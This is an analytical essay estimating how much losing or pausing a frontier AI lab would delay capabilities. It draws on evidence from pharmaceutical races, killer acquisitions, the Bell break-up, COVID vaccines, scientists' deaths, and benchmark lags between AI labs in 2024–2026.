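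The last row of the table is the most useful for judging replaceability because it covers cases where a competitor left and its rivals learned little about their own chances. On average, these exits didn't change how likely rivals were to quit, which supports the assumption that rivals carry on as before. When few other projects targeted the same disease, rivals became less likely to quit, presumably because the prize was now larger. AI, with its handful of frontier labs, is closer to that case. But Krieger's data show only whether a project continued, so we can't tell whether the company put more or less effort into it.

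When a competitor leaves, its rivals also stop learning from its research. Companies with an above-average number of rivals using the same mechanism abandoned projects at a 24% higher rate. Krieger's explanation is that these companies take on riskier projects because they expect to learn early from their rivals' trials whether to stop. If that is right, the remaining companies may try fewer risky ideas after a competitor leaves, which would add to the delay even if they all stay in the race.

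### Drugs that a buyer shuts down

Some projects end because a competitor buys them. Questcor had a monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and then did not develop it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied how common this is.

The study tracked 16,015 drug projects, begun between 1989 and 2010, through changes of ownership. It compared three groups: drugs bought by companies that already had a drug or project for the same disease with the same mechanism, drugs bought by companies with no such overlap, and drugs that nobody bought. Before the purchases, all three groups made similar progress. Afterwards, the overlapping drugs were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than the other purchased drugs. The study estimates that 5.3 to 7.4% of acquisitions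 were made to end the drug's development.

The consultancy Economists Incorporated offers a more innocent explanation in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. A buyer that already knows the mechanism may recognize a hopeless drug sooner. That could account for some of the early closures, but it doesn't explain why purchases of overlapping drugs, unlike other purchases, were unusually common just below the value at which US buyers have to notify the antitrust authorities. The overlapping drugs bought just below that threshold were also much less likely to reach the market than those bought just above it.

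Cunningham, Ederer and Ma calculate that without killer acquisitions, the industry would continue over 4% more of its drug development. This measures lost work, and we can't convert it into a delay without knowing whether another company later developed something similar. The delays may have been long, though, because the closures were concentrated in markets with few competing drugs. An acquirer gains most from shutting down a rival when nobody else is about to replace it, so these exits are a biased sample, and the typical competitor may be easier to replace.

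The study also found that only 22% of the inventors at the acquired firms ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive there than before. Some of the others may have joined different competitors, but the figure is a reason to doubt that the staff of a closed AI lab would move to the company that took it over and continue their work there.

### Do drug companies race at all?

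If companies are racing, each should change its spending when its rivals change theirs. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, looked for this in confidential records of ten large drug companies' spending on individual research programs over more than 17 years. Spending at different companies was only weakly related, and the link disappeared when the researchers accounted for new scientific opportunities that affected every company. Changes in spending at different companies were also unrelated.

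Iain Cockburn, describing the work in the collection *Risk and Return* (Office of Health Economics, 1999), wrote that the best predictor of a company's spending on a program was its spending the year before. Companies usually kept funding fairly steady for three to five years, so if one had left, the others might not have adjusted much for several years.

Cockburn and Henderson studied the search for promising compounds, which may be less of a race than the trials that follow, and they didn't study exits. Cockburn also points out that a company far behind may already have given up, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, and would then not react to the leader's spending.

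The clearest finding was that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive. In a winner-takes-all race, one company's success should leave less for the others to find. Because of such spillovers, removing a competitor could make the rest slower.

In the 24-month memoryless race between four equal labs, removing one lab would deprive each survivor of a third of its rivals' results. If the drug companies' ratio held for a change this large, each survivor would be about 7% less productive, and the delay from losing one lab would grow from 8 months to about 10. These figures are rough because the ratio comes from ordinary differences between companies, and some fields may be productive for everyone at once for reasons that Cockburn and Henderson couldn't measure.

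### The break-up of the Bell System

Bell Laboratories, whose researchers invented the transistor and developed cellular telephone technology, belonged to the Bell System, which ran most telephone service in the United States. AT&T, its parent company, agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case. The separation took effect on 1 January 1984, and some observers feared it would ruin the laboratory.

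*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell held patents before the case with similar technologies in which it held few or none. Patenting by US inventors followed the same trend in both groups until 1982. From then until 1990, it was 19% higher in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicts, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 31%. Inventors also worked on a wider range of problems, and the number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by about 9%.

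After the break-up, Bell's successors filed 24% fewer patents than a hypothetical company made from a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose combined patent numbers had matched Bell's beforehand. But in a similar comparison of highly cited patents, the successors filed about 16 more a year. Companies outside the Bell System increased their patenting by about 21%, which more than made up for Bell's decline.

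The increase at other companies was about 1,090 patents a year, more than twice Bell's usual output of 450. Bell Laboratories stayed open during this period, but Bell lost control of the local telephone networks, which competitors had accused it of using to keep out their equipment and long-distance services. In 1982 the Bell System bought 92% of its telecommunications equipment from its own manufacturer, and by 1986 this had fallen to 58%. Closing the laboratory while leaving the networks in Bell's hands would not have given other companies this opening, so the increase doesn't show that the country could have lost the laboratory and still produced more patents.

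A patent count also gives a minor switch the same weight as the transistor, so it can't show how long anyone would have waited for Bell's most important inventions.

The Bell break-up is better evidence about a company that holds back its competitors. If an AI lab's owner also controlled chips or computing services that other labs needed and used them to hold those labs back, breaking up that owner could bring a capability forward. Existing companies would probably benefit first, since firms that already had patents accounted for 63% of the increase after the Bell break-up. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of about 15% in oil technologies after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport to hold back competitors in much the same way.

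A lab can also be first without making an invention available any sooner. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Laboratories in 1934. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought customers would make fewer calls if someone might record them. Losing Bell Laboratories that year would not have delayed the public's access to the answering machine.

### The race for a COVID-19 vaccine

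Research teams often stop when a competitor finishes first, but the companies developing COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 kept going because the world needed more than one supplier. We therefore know when the second and third teams finished. Wellcome's *A year of Covid-19* gives the main dates.

| Vaccine | First trial participants | First late-stage results | First authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 29 April | 9 November | 2 December (UK) |
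| Moderna | 16 March | 16 November | 18 December (US) |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 23 April | 23 November | 30 December (UK) |

If Pfizer and BioNTech had dropped out and nobody else's dates had changed, the first of these results would have come a week later and the first authorization 16 days later. If Moderna had dropped out too, the results would have come two weeks later and the authorization four weeks later. The delay in authorization also depends on the country. US regulators authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December, according to The Business Standard's *Where are we in the Covid-19 vaccine race?*, so Americans would have waited only one more week for Moderna's.

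These gaps are very short compared with the length of the race. The first results came about 43 weeks after the World Health Organization announced that it had received the virus's genetic sequence. If three equal teams had been running a memoryless race with an average wait of 10 months for the first to finish, the second would have finished an average of 15 months later. The teams didn't progress at the same steady pace either, since Moderna began testing on people six weeks before BioNTech but finished second.

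Shared inputs probably explain much of the close finish. Every team could start from the same published sequence, and each late-stage trial had to wait until enough volunteers caught the virus. The race was also unusually crowded, with more than 20 vaccines in development by the end of February. We shouldn't expect a gap as short as one week in a race with three teams and no common start date.

Who came first depends on the definition of success. Gulf News reported that China began emergency vaccinations in July and Russia started vaccinating in August, before their late-stage trials had finished. Removing Pfizer and BioNTech would therefore not have delayed the first vaccine to be used, but it would have delayed the first one with strong trial evidence by about a week.

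Most people, however, were waiting for their own dose rather than the first one. Oman Observer's *Frontrunners emerge in race for COVID-19 vaccine* reported that Pfizer expected to supply 1.3 billion doses by the end of 2021, while AstraZeneca planned up to 3 billion. If both companies had met these targets at an even pace over the year, together they would have produced 1.3 billion doses in less than four months, while Pfizer alone would have needed all twelve. In that case, removing AstraZeneca, which came third, would not have changed when the first vaccine arrived, but it would have delayed the 1.3 billionth dose by more than eight months.

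AI models are much easier to copy than vaccines, but a company still needs chips to run a model for millions of people. Removing a lab might therefore barely delay a capability but still make it scarce or expensive for a while if the lab's chips went unused.

### What a withdrawal on safety grounds would tell rivals

The one-week estimate for the vaccine assumes that Pfizer and BioNTech left for a reason that didn't affect Moderna, such as a contract dispute. Both vaccines used messenger RNA, a technique no approved vaccine had used before. According to BioPharma Dive, the two good results together made researchers sure the technique worked. If Pfizer had left because its trial failed, Moderna's vaccine would probably have been in trouble too, and the world might have had to wait for Oxford's, which used a different technique.

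An AI lab's exit could also reveal that a method doesn't work. If a lab spent billions on a new training method and then announced that it had failed, other labs using that method might give up on it. Much of the long delay that followed would come from the method's failure, which the others would have discovered eventually, so attributing all of it to the lab's exit would overstate the effect of removing the lab.

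In drug development, a safety failure is bad news for similar drugs because regulators may reject them for the same reason. If an AI lab stopped because its model seemed dangerous, a rival may see no commercial reason to stop unless the law forbids releasing such a model, since a model can be dangerous to the public and still very profitable for the company that sells it. The announcement might even encourage rivals by confirming that the capability is within reach. A withdrawal on safety grounds would therefore usually resemble the cases where a competitor's exit gave drug companies no bad news about their own projects, and they mostly continued them.

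Rivals would be more discouraged if the lab had found a fault that would also make their products fail, such as a training method that produced models that ignored users' instructions. They would then need to know whether they shared the fault. Krieger cites a review of AstraZeneca's drug projects in which about half the safety failures were related to the drug's intended biological target, so another drug aimed at that target might have the same problem. The other half came from unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which a different compound might avoid. Rivals could tell these cases apart more easily if the lab published its evidence than if it only said it was worried.

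The effect of the warning would also depend on who gave it. Companies with drugs in phase III, the final stage of trials, didn't react when a competitor's drug failed in phase II, probably because they already had better evidence of their own. A leading AI lab might likewise ignore a warning from a lab a year behind. News of a failure also seems to matter more in a small field. When a drug failed in a different disease, companies with few other rivals using the same mechanism became 88% more likely to abandon their projects, compared with 16% for those with many.

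In Krieger's study, the large majority of projects were still running six months after even the most discouraging news. Irving's conditional pause could spread only if labs responded much more strongly than that.

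## How much individual scientists and inventors matter

Drug companies usually drop out of a race for a reason connected with it, such as a failed trial, so it is hard to separate the effect of the exit from the effect of the reason. A scientist's sudden death, from a heart attack for example, is a cleaner test because it is unrelated to how well the research was going. Economists can compare the people and research fields the scientist left behind with similar ones that lost nobody. They call this a *natural experiment* because chance removes people much as an experimenter would. A government that dismisses scientists because of their ancestry creates a similar experiment.

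Researchers have used these events to measure how much output a scientist's collaborators lose and how much the whole field loses. Those losses don't measure how much later a discovery is made without the scientist. Suppose a chemist who would have found a new drug in 2030 dies in 2026. Her collaborators might then publish 8% fewer papers whether another laboratory finds the drug in 2030 or nobody finds it until 2050.

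### Losing a collaborator

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It compared 5,267 of their co-authors with scientists whose careers had been similar up to that point but whose star co-authors were still alive. After a star died, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group and didn't recover. The paper measured output by counting publications, giving more weight to those in widely cited journals.

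Some of that loss was papers the co-authors would have written with the star, but their output with other people also fell, by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because they were still working through the star's last ideas. The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics were most similar to the star's, and 6.5% for the rest. Co-authors lost no more when the star had sat on the panels that award government grants, so Azoulay and colleagues think losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing the star's influence. They couldn't rule out other kinds of influence, such as recommending a co-author's paper to a journal editor.

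Most inventors are not stars. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and compared the two inventors' co-inventors. Eight years after a death, the dead inventor's co-inventors earned 4% less than the living inventor's and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

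Most of this loss came from joint work that could no longer happen. Over the whole period after a death, the co-inventors' patents fell by about 9%, but the patents they produced without the deceased fell by only about 3%. People who had worked with the deceased for longer, or on a larger share of their patents, lost more. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that the survivors lost *team-specific capital*, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only with a particular partner.

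Other inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the deceased lost nothing. Their patenting rose slightly, possibly because they took over some of the deceased's resources or got a promotion the deceased would have received.

If research slowed in proportion to these losses, a 24-month project would take about 26 months with an 8% loss and 28 months with a 15% loss. The world would get the result that much later only if no rival finished sooner.

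### Newcomers to the field

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at what scientists who had not collaborated with a star did after the star's death. They studied 452 star life scientists who died while still active, not all of them suddenly. They defined 3,076 narrow subfields around these stars' recent papers, grouping papers on closely related topics, and compared them with subfields whose stars were still alive.

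After a star scientist died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Because the collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the modest rise among everyone else fully offset their decline by the fifth year. Overall, the subfield's output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is imprecise.

These totals leave out the star's own papers. Newcomers replaced the papers the collaborators would have written, but we don't know whether they also replaced the star's. A 5% rise would be enough to replace the star's papers only if the star had been writing no more than about one paper for every 20 by everyone else.

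The extra papers came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These newcomers tackled its main questions but drew on newer ideas from other fields and mostly didn't cite the star. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A star's death can therefore delay results that the star's approach would have produced and bring forward results that need a different approach.

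More newcomers arrived after the deaths of the most eminent stars, which suggests that these people had stayed away because they were reluctant to compete with a famous expert. Followers in Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race model similarly drop out because they expect the leader to win. The stars rarely had the formal power to keep newcomers out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel, and only three had edited a journal.

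The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work in other subfields. A study of the star's subfield alone would miss any discoveries that this shift delayed in the others.

These results are compatible with the lasting losses in *Superstar Extinction*. The star's collaborators stay less productive, and the field recovers because other people join it. But a field's output can recover even if nobody makes a particular discovery that the star would have made. If a star was two years from proving a theorem and the newcomers prefer computer simulations, the number of papers could return to normal while the theorem remains unproved for decades.

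### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that forced Jewish and politically unwanted scientists out of German universities. Some departments lost many people and others lost none. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used these dismissals to measure the value of scientists, and the bombing of universities in the Second World War to measure that of buildings and equipment.

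When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and remained lower in the long run. One standard deviation is roughly the typical difference between a department and the average. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists reduced output much more, because stars had attracted other successful scientists.

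Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed behind. According to Jaravel and colleagues' summary, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a researcher's output by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but losing other colleagues at the same university had no such effect. So the departments' long decline probably resulted less from the remaining scientists getting worse than from the difficulty of hiring equally good replacements for those who had left.

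Many of the scientists dismissed from German departments carried on working in Britain or the United States, where universities gained some of what the German ones had lost. A study of the German departments alone would therefore greatly overestimate how long the dismissals delayed these scientists' next discoveries. Similarly, an AI lab that lost its best researchers to rivals could fall permanently behind without much delay to new capabilities.

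### Does the ability lie in the inventors or the firm?

After a lab closes, its people can still work elsewhere. If the lab succeeded because of those individuals, they can take most of its ability with them, but much of that ability is lost if it depended on how the organization worked.

In *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the contributions of inventors from those of firms. Their data, according to NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?*, covered 37 years of patents by more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed American companies. The crucial evidence in studies like this comes from inventors who change employers. If someone produces ten patents a year at one company and ten at the next, the ability seems to belong to the person, but if everyone who joins a certain company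 becomes more productive there, the company deserves some of the credit.

By this method, differences between inventors were 5 to 10 times as important as differences between firms in explaining how much inventors produced. The ratio was 4 to 5 in an earlier draft by Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters (2017), so its exact size depends on the details of the analysis.

Inventors might still produce much less without a firm. The study can't show the value of anything that all the companies provided, such as salaries and working laboratories, because these shared resources can't explain differences in inventors' output. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a company with a tenth of the computing power loses something that inventors in most of these industries probably never had to do without.

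Inventors also depend on each other. The Bhaskarabhatla study found that talented inventors tend to join firms that employ other talented inventors, and Jaravel's results suggest that inventors are worth more as a team than separately. Bankruptcies provide a test of this because the inventors outlast the firm. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye) found that American inventors who relied on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. An earlier version of the paper, *Bankruptcy, Team-specific Human Capital, and Innovation*, reports that the quality of inventors' patents fell further if the bankruptcy broke up their team.

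But former teammates often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Baghai and colleagues conclude that the job market and company sales preserve many teams, which limits the damage. A bankrupt company may have managed its inventors badly, so people leaving a successful AI lab might not improve in the same way. Even so, a rival that hires a whole research group will probably lose less time than one that hires the same people one by one after they scatter.

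### Discoveries that seemed far ahead of their time

To estimate how long a discovery would have taken without its discoverer, historians have to reconstruct what other people knew and were working on. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, Claude Shannon's theory of information and Albert Einstein's general relativity are common examples of discoveries that might have taken decades longer. People choose these examples because no rival seems to have been close, so we can't use them to estimate how common such discoveries are.

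Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed pea plants and found that a trait such as white flowers could vanish in one generation and return in about a quarter of the next. He published his results in 1866, but few scientists paid attention. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results within months of each other, and biologists began to build on them.

Mendel was therefore 34 years ahead of anyone else, but he may not have brought genetics forward by much. Without him, the laws of inheritance would have been discovered up to 34 years later, but biologists might have started using them at about the same time, because they ignored the laws until other people were ready to rediscover them.

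That second estimate assumes that the later scientists didn't need Mendel. De Vries and Correns had both read his 1866 paper by the time they published, and historians disagree about how much it helped them interpret their own results. Historians also doubt that Tschermak fully understood Mendel's laws. Without that paper, biologists might have had the same data in 1900 and needed a few more years to explain it.

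In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed how to measure information and how to calculate how much of it a noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line, can carry. Engineers had generally assumed that they could keep reducing errors only by sending messages more and more slowly. Shannon proved that every such channel has a maximum rate, and that at any rate below it, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Nobody else is known to have been close to proving this.

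Other parts of Shannon's theory had several discoverers. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley worked on measuring the transmission of information at the same company in the 1920s. Norbert Wiener published a similar measure of information in 1948, and William Tuller and Jacques Laplume independently found formulas for the capacity of a noisy channel at about the same time. Without Shannon, engineers would probably have had these pieces almost as soon, but somebody would still have had to prove the theorem about codes and combine it with the rest. With so many people working on related problems, a delay of several years seems more likely than several decades, though this is a guess.

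The practical delay is harder to judge. Engineers didn't build codes that came very close to Shannon's limit until the 1990s, so a few years' wait for the theorem might have made little difference to telephones. But engineers knew such codes were possible, and kept looking for them, because of the theorem.

Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in November 1915. He reportedly told the physicist Leopold Infeld that others would soon have found special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, but that general relativity might still have been unknown decades later. Physicists were under little pressure to replace Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, which worked very well except for a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Gunnar Nordström proposed a simpler theory before Einstein finished, but it predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly.

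If Einstein had died in October 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert might have finished general relativity within months. Hilbert presented his own version of the theory on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer, and the two were exchanging letters in November. Surviving printer's proofs also suggest that Hilbert's first version differed from the final theory. Hilbert might never have taken up the problem if Einstein had died in 1907, when Einstein was just starting to work on gravity.

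Without Einstein, physicists could have reached general relativity by another route. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli published equations for a type of particle that match Einstein's theory when gravity is weak, and by the mid-1960s Richard Feynman and Steven Weinberg had worked out how to get from such a particle towards the full theory. Those dates suggest a delay of roughly 25 to 50 years. It could have been longer, since all four knew Einstein's theory and could check their results against it.

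Of the three, general relativity is the best candidate for a discovery that depended on one person for decades, but only if we remove Einstein early. People make a similar claim about the few early believers in large language models, but that claim also applies to removing them early, not to removing a lab today.

### From one person to a lab of thousands

A frontier lab does many people's work, so the delays from losing it could add up as they would for Merton's scientific genius.

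A lab also makes up a much larger share of its field than one scientist does. When an inventor dies, colleagues at the same firm can take over the work, and they lose little or nothing. If the whole firm closes, those colleagues stop working too. Losing any one researcher may therefore do little harm to a lab, even though the lab itself would be hard for the field to replace.

Newcomers are less likely to fill the gap in AI than in biology, because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin expect insiders to take over in fields that need expensive, specialized equipment, and they leave open whether their results apply to industry. When they looked separately at subfields with many large clinical trials, the most capital-intensive part of their data, they found effects of similar size, but those subfields made up only a tenth of the sample.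 In AI, the likely replacements are labs that already compete at the frontier. They could respond much faster than the newcomers in biology, who took about five years to make up for the collaborators' lost papers, but they may also keep using much the same methods.

The length of the delay could depend most on what happens to the lab's staff. If four equal labs that duplicate no work would finish a project in 24 months, losing one lab's work entirely would extend it to 32 months. If that lab's researchers all join the other three labs, bring enough chips with them and become 15% less productive, the project would take about 25 months. If half of them do this and the other half leave the field, it would take 28 months.

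The 15% figure is for inventors eight years after they lost one co-inventor. The effect could be larger for a researcher who loses a whole team at once, or smaller for one who moves with the team. During a pause, the field loses all of the lab's work on the capability, but the lab can restart with its teams intact.

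## How quickly frontier AI labs match each other

The runner-up gaps for vaccines or protein structures may not apply to AI, but we can also measure the gaps between AI labs. The labs release new models every few weeks, and outsiders test them on the same *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of problems.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale of model capability. Epoch AI estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. It sets the scale arbitrarily, fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

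A model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first model to score at least as high. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. The first model to score at least that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind.

Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

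### Why one model can have several lags

The best score rises in jumps, so a small difference in a model's score can substantially change its measured lag. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.16 in August 2026, six months after GPT-5.3 Codex first passed that level. If Muse Spark had scored a tenth of a point less, the older GPT-5.2 Pro would have been the first model to reach its score, and Meta's lag would have been 7.8 months. Fitting a straight line through the record-holders' scores avoids this problem and gives a lag of 7.6 months, but the line can hide real breakthroughs.

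The choice of benchmarks matters even more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) used a preliminary ECI score to estimate that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On another index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

Which lab leads can depend on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra took the top ECI score in September 2026, it set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Three points is about eleven weeks of progress. Removing Anthropic then might have delayed a coding capability by a couple of months without delaying a mathematical one.

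The scores are also uncertain, typically by two or three points either way for the best models, or roughly two or three months of progress. They change as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, rose from 166 at first to 169 by late October. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a new method for estimating the chance that one model is more capable than another. The method gives a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, though both score 169.

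Unreleased models may be the largest source of error. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it with restricted access on 7 April. scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, on 23 April, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, on 9 June. Going by public releases, Anthropic reached this level seven weeks after OpenAI, but it may have got there first. We can't be sure, because the February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the April one, and OpenAI presumably also had its model for some time before releasing it.

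These lags all measure how long labs took to match earlier models. The runner-up gap is how long the next lab will take to match today's leader, which can be very different. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview launched, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the models it had caught up with.

### The latest lags

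For each of eight labs, this table gives the best model with a published ECI score and that model's lag on the day it came out. The scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are from October and November 2026, and the rest are from the start of September.

| Lab | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | None, set the record |
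| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Early September | 169 | None, set the record |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 166 | About 1.3 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | 5.9 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2 months |

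OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI.

A lab's public lag at a single moment can be misleading, as Google's was in September. Early that month, its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, a level OpenAI had passed six months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon then scored 166, about six weeks behind the leaders, or four weeks if we count from its release to selected partners on 30 September. Google is unlikely to have made up five months in a few weeks. It had released only its smaller Flash models since February, so its public lag grew while it was presumably working on a larger one. Anyone relying on the public scores in September would have greatly overestimated how long Google would need to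 replace a leading lab.

Lags have varied widely for other labs too. Between spring 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic's lag behind a trend line ranged from 1.2 to 7.1 months, and Meta's from 5.0 to 19.5 months. OpenAI and Google were sometimes ahead of the line.

If several leading labs stopped together, the replacement might be an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. But the average difference in scores was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to make up at the frontier's usual pace. The lag also seems to be longer on benchmarks with private questions. In mid-2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on these, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models tune them more aggressively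 for known benchmarks.

If progress speeds up, the same difference in points will represent less time. Globaia's *The Acceleration* summarizes an analysis of Anthropic's released and internal models by the independent evaluator METR. METR estimated that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, nearly twice their earlier pace. A five-point lead equals more than four months of progress at 14 points a year, but only about two months at 29. However, METR's estimate covers one lab and was lower when METR added other labs' models.

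### Who gets there first

The expected delay from removing a lab depends on both how often that lab comes first and how far behind the runner-up is. In Epoch AI's September data, the record passed from one lab to another nine times between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and June 2026. OpenAI regained the record with GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic regained it with Fable 5.2 in November, bringing the total to eleven. Globaia counts twelve changes, perhaps because Epoch had revised some scores by then.

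The lead changed eleven times in less than four years, but OpenAI held the record for about 81% of that time, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. Google's two leads, in spring and autumn 2025, lasted 16 and 23 days. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 but released on 16 April 2025. If we count from the publication date instead of the release date, Google never led that spring.

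A better guide is the time between the first and second labs to reach each whole-number score from 127 to 161. Across these 35 scores, the second lab was 64 days behind the first on average. The median gap was 47 days, the shortest was 12 days and the longest was seven months.

| Lab that got there first | Number of levels | Average wait for the second lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28 | 72 days |
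| Google DeepMind | 5 | 20 days |
| Anthropic | 2 | 66 days |

Gaps this short fit better with steady progress, or with labs that learn from each other and wait for the same chips, than with a memoryless race. In a memoryless race, the gap between the winner and the runner-up would usually be longer than the time the winner had taken.

OpenAI's 28 wins are weaker evidence than they sound, because a single release can pass several levels at once, and all 35 levels came from 13 releases. OpenAI's past dominance may also be a poor predictor of who will lead next. Anthropic was the first to reach every level from 170 to 174, and scaling01 estimated in July that Anthropic's scores were rising by about 18 points a year, compared with 14 for OpenAI.

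### The case of reasoning models

The index measures capability as a single quantity, but people who doubt that labs are replaceable often have a particular breakthrough in mind. The clearest recent example is the reasoning model, which OpenAI released first. We also know when rivals released theirs.

| Date | Model | ECI | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 135.8 | |
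| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 142.7 | 3.2 months |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 4.3 months |
| 21 January 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 4.3 months |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 5.4 months |
| 31 March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 6.6 months |

The table leaves out some early previews. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and reported similar results on some mathematics tests. Google released its first experimental version of Flash Thinking in December.

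The gap therefore depends on which OpenAI result a rival has to match. Within ten weeks of o1-preview's release, a rival had a working demonstration, and within 4.3 months a rival had a better model. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than five weeks after the full version of o1 but scored three points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first rival to pass o1, 3.4 months after o1's release.

All of these rivals appeared after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. If they needed that demonstration, removing OpenAI would have caused a longer delay than the dates suggest.

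If nobody had built a reasoning model, and conventional models had kept improving by about 6 points a year, they would have reached o1's score in about spring 2026, some 16 months after o1 did. GPT-4.5, the last model in Epoch AI's conventional series, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 5.5 months after OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had reached 136.6. Losing the idea would have caused a much longer delay than losing OpenAI, provided that somebody else would have had the idea at about the same time.

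### Meta falls behind

Nobody has removed a frontier lab, but Meta came close to dropping out of the race. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B matched a score that the best model had reached only 33 days earlier. By April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick was almost seven months behind, and Meta then released no stronger model for a year. Just before Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, its best public model was at a level that OpenAI had passed nearly 19 months earlier.

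Frontier progress did not slow noticeably while Meta was absent. The best score rose by 13.9 points between April 2025 and April 2026, compared with the usual 14 points a year.

This is weak evidence that losing a leading lab would do no harm, because Meta never held the record in Epoch's data. In a steady-progress race, removing a laggard causes no delay. Meta's absence could have slowed the frontier only indirectly, for example by leaving other labs with fewer published methods to build on.

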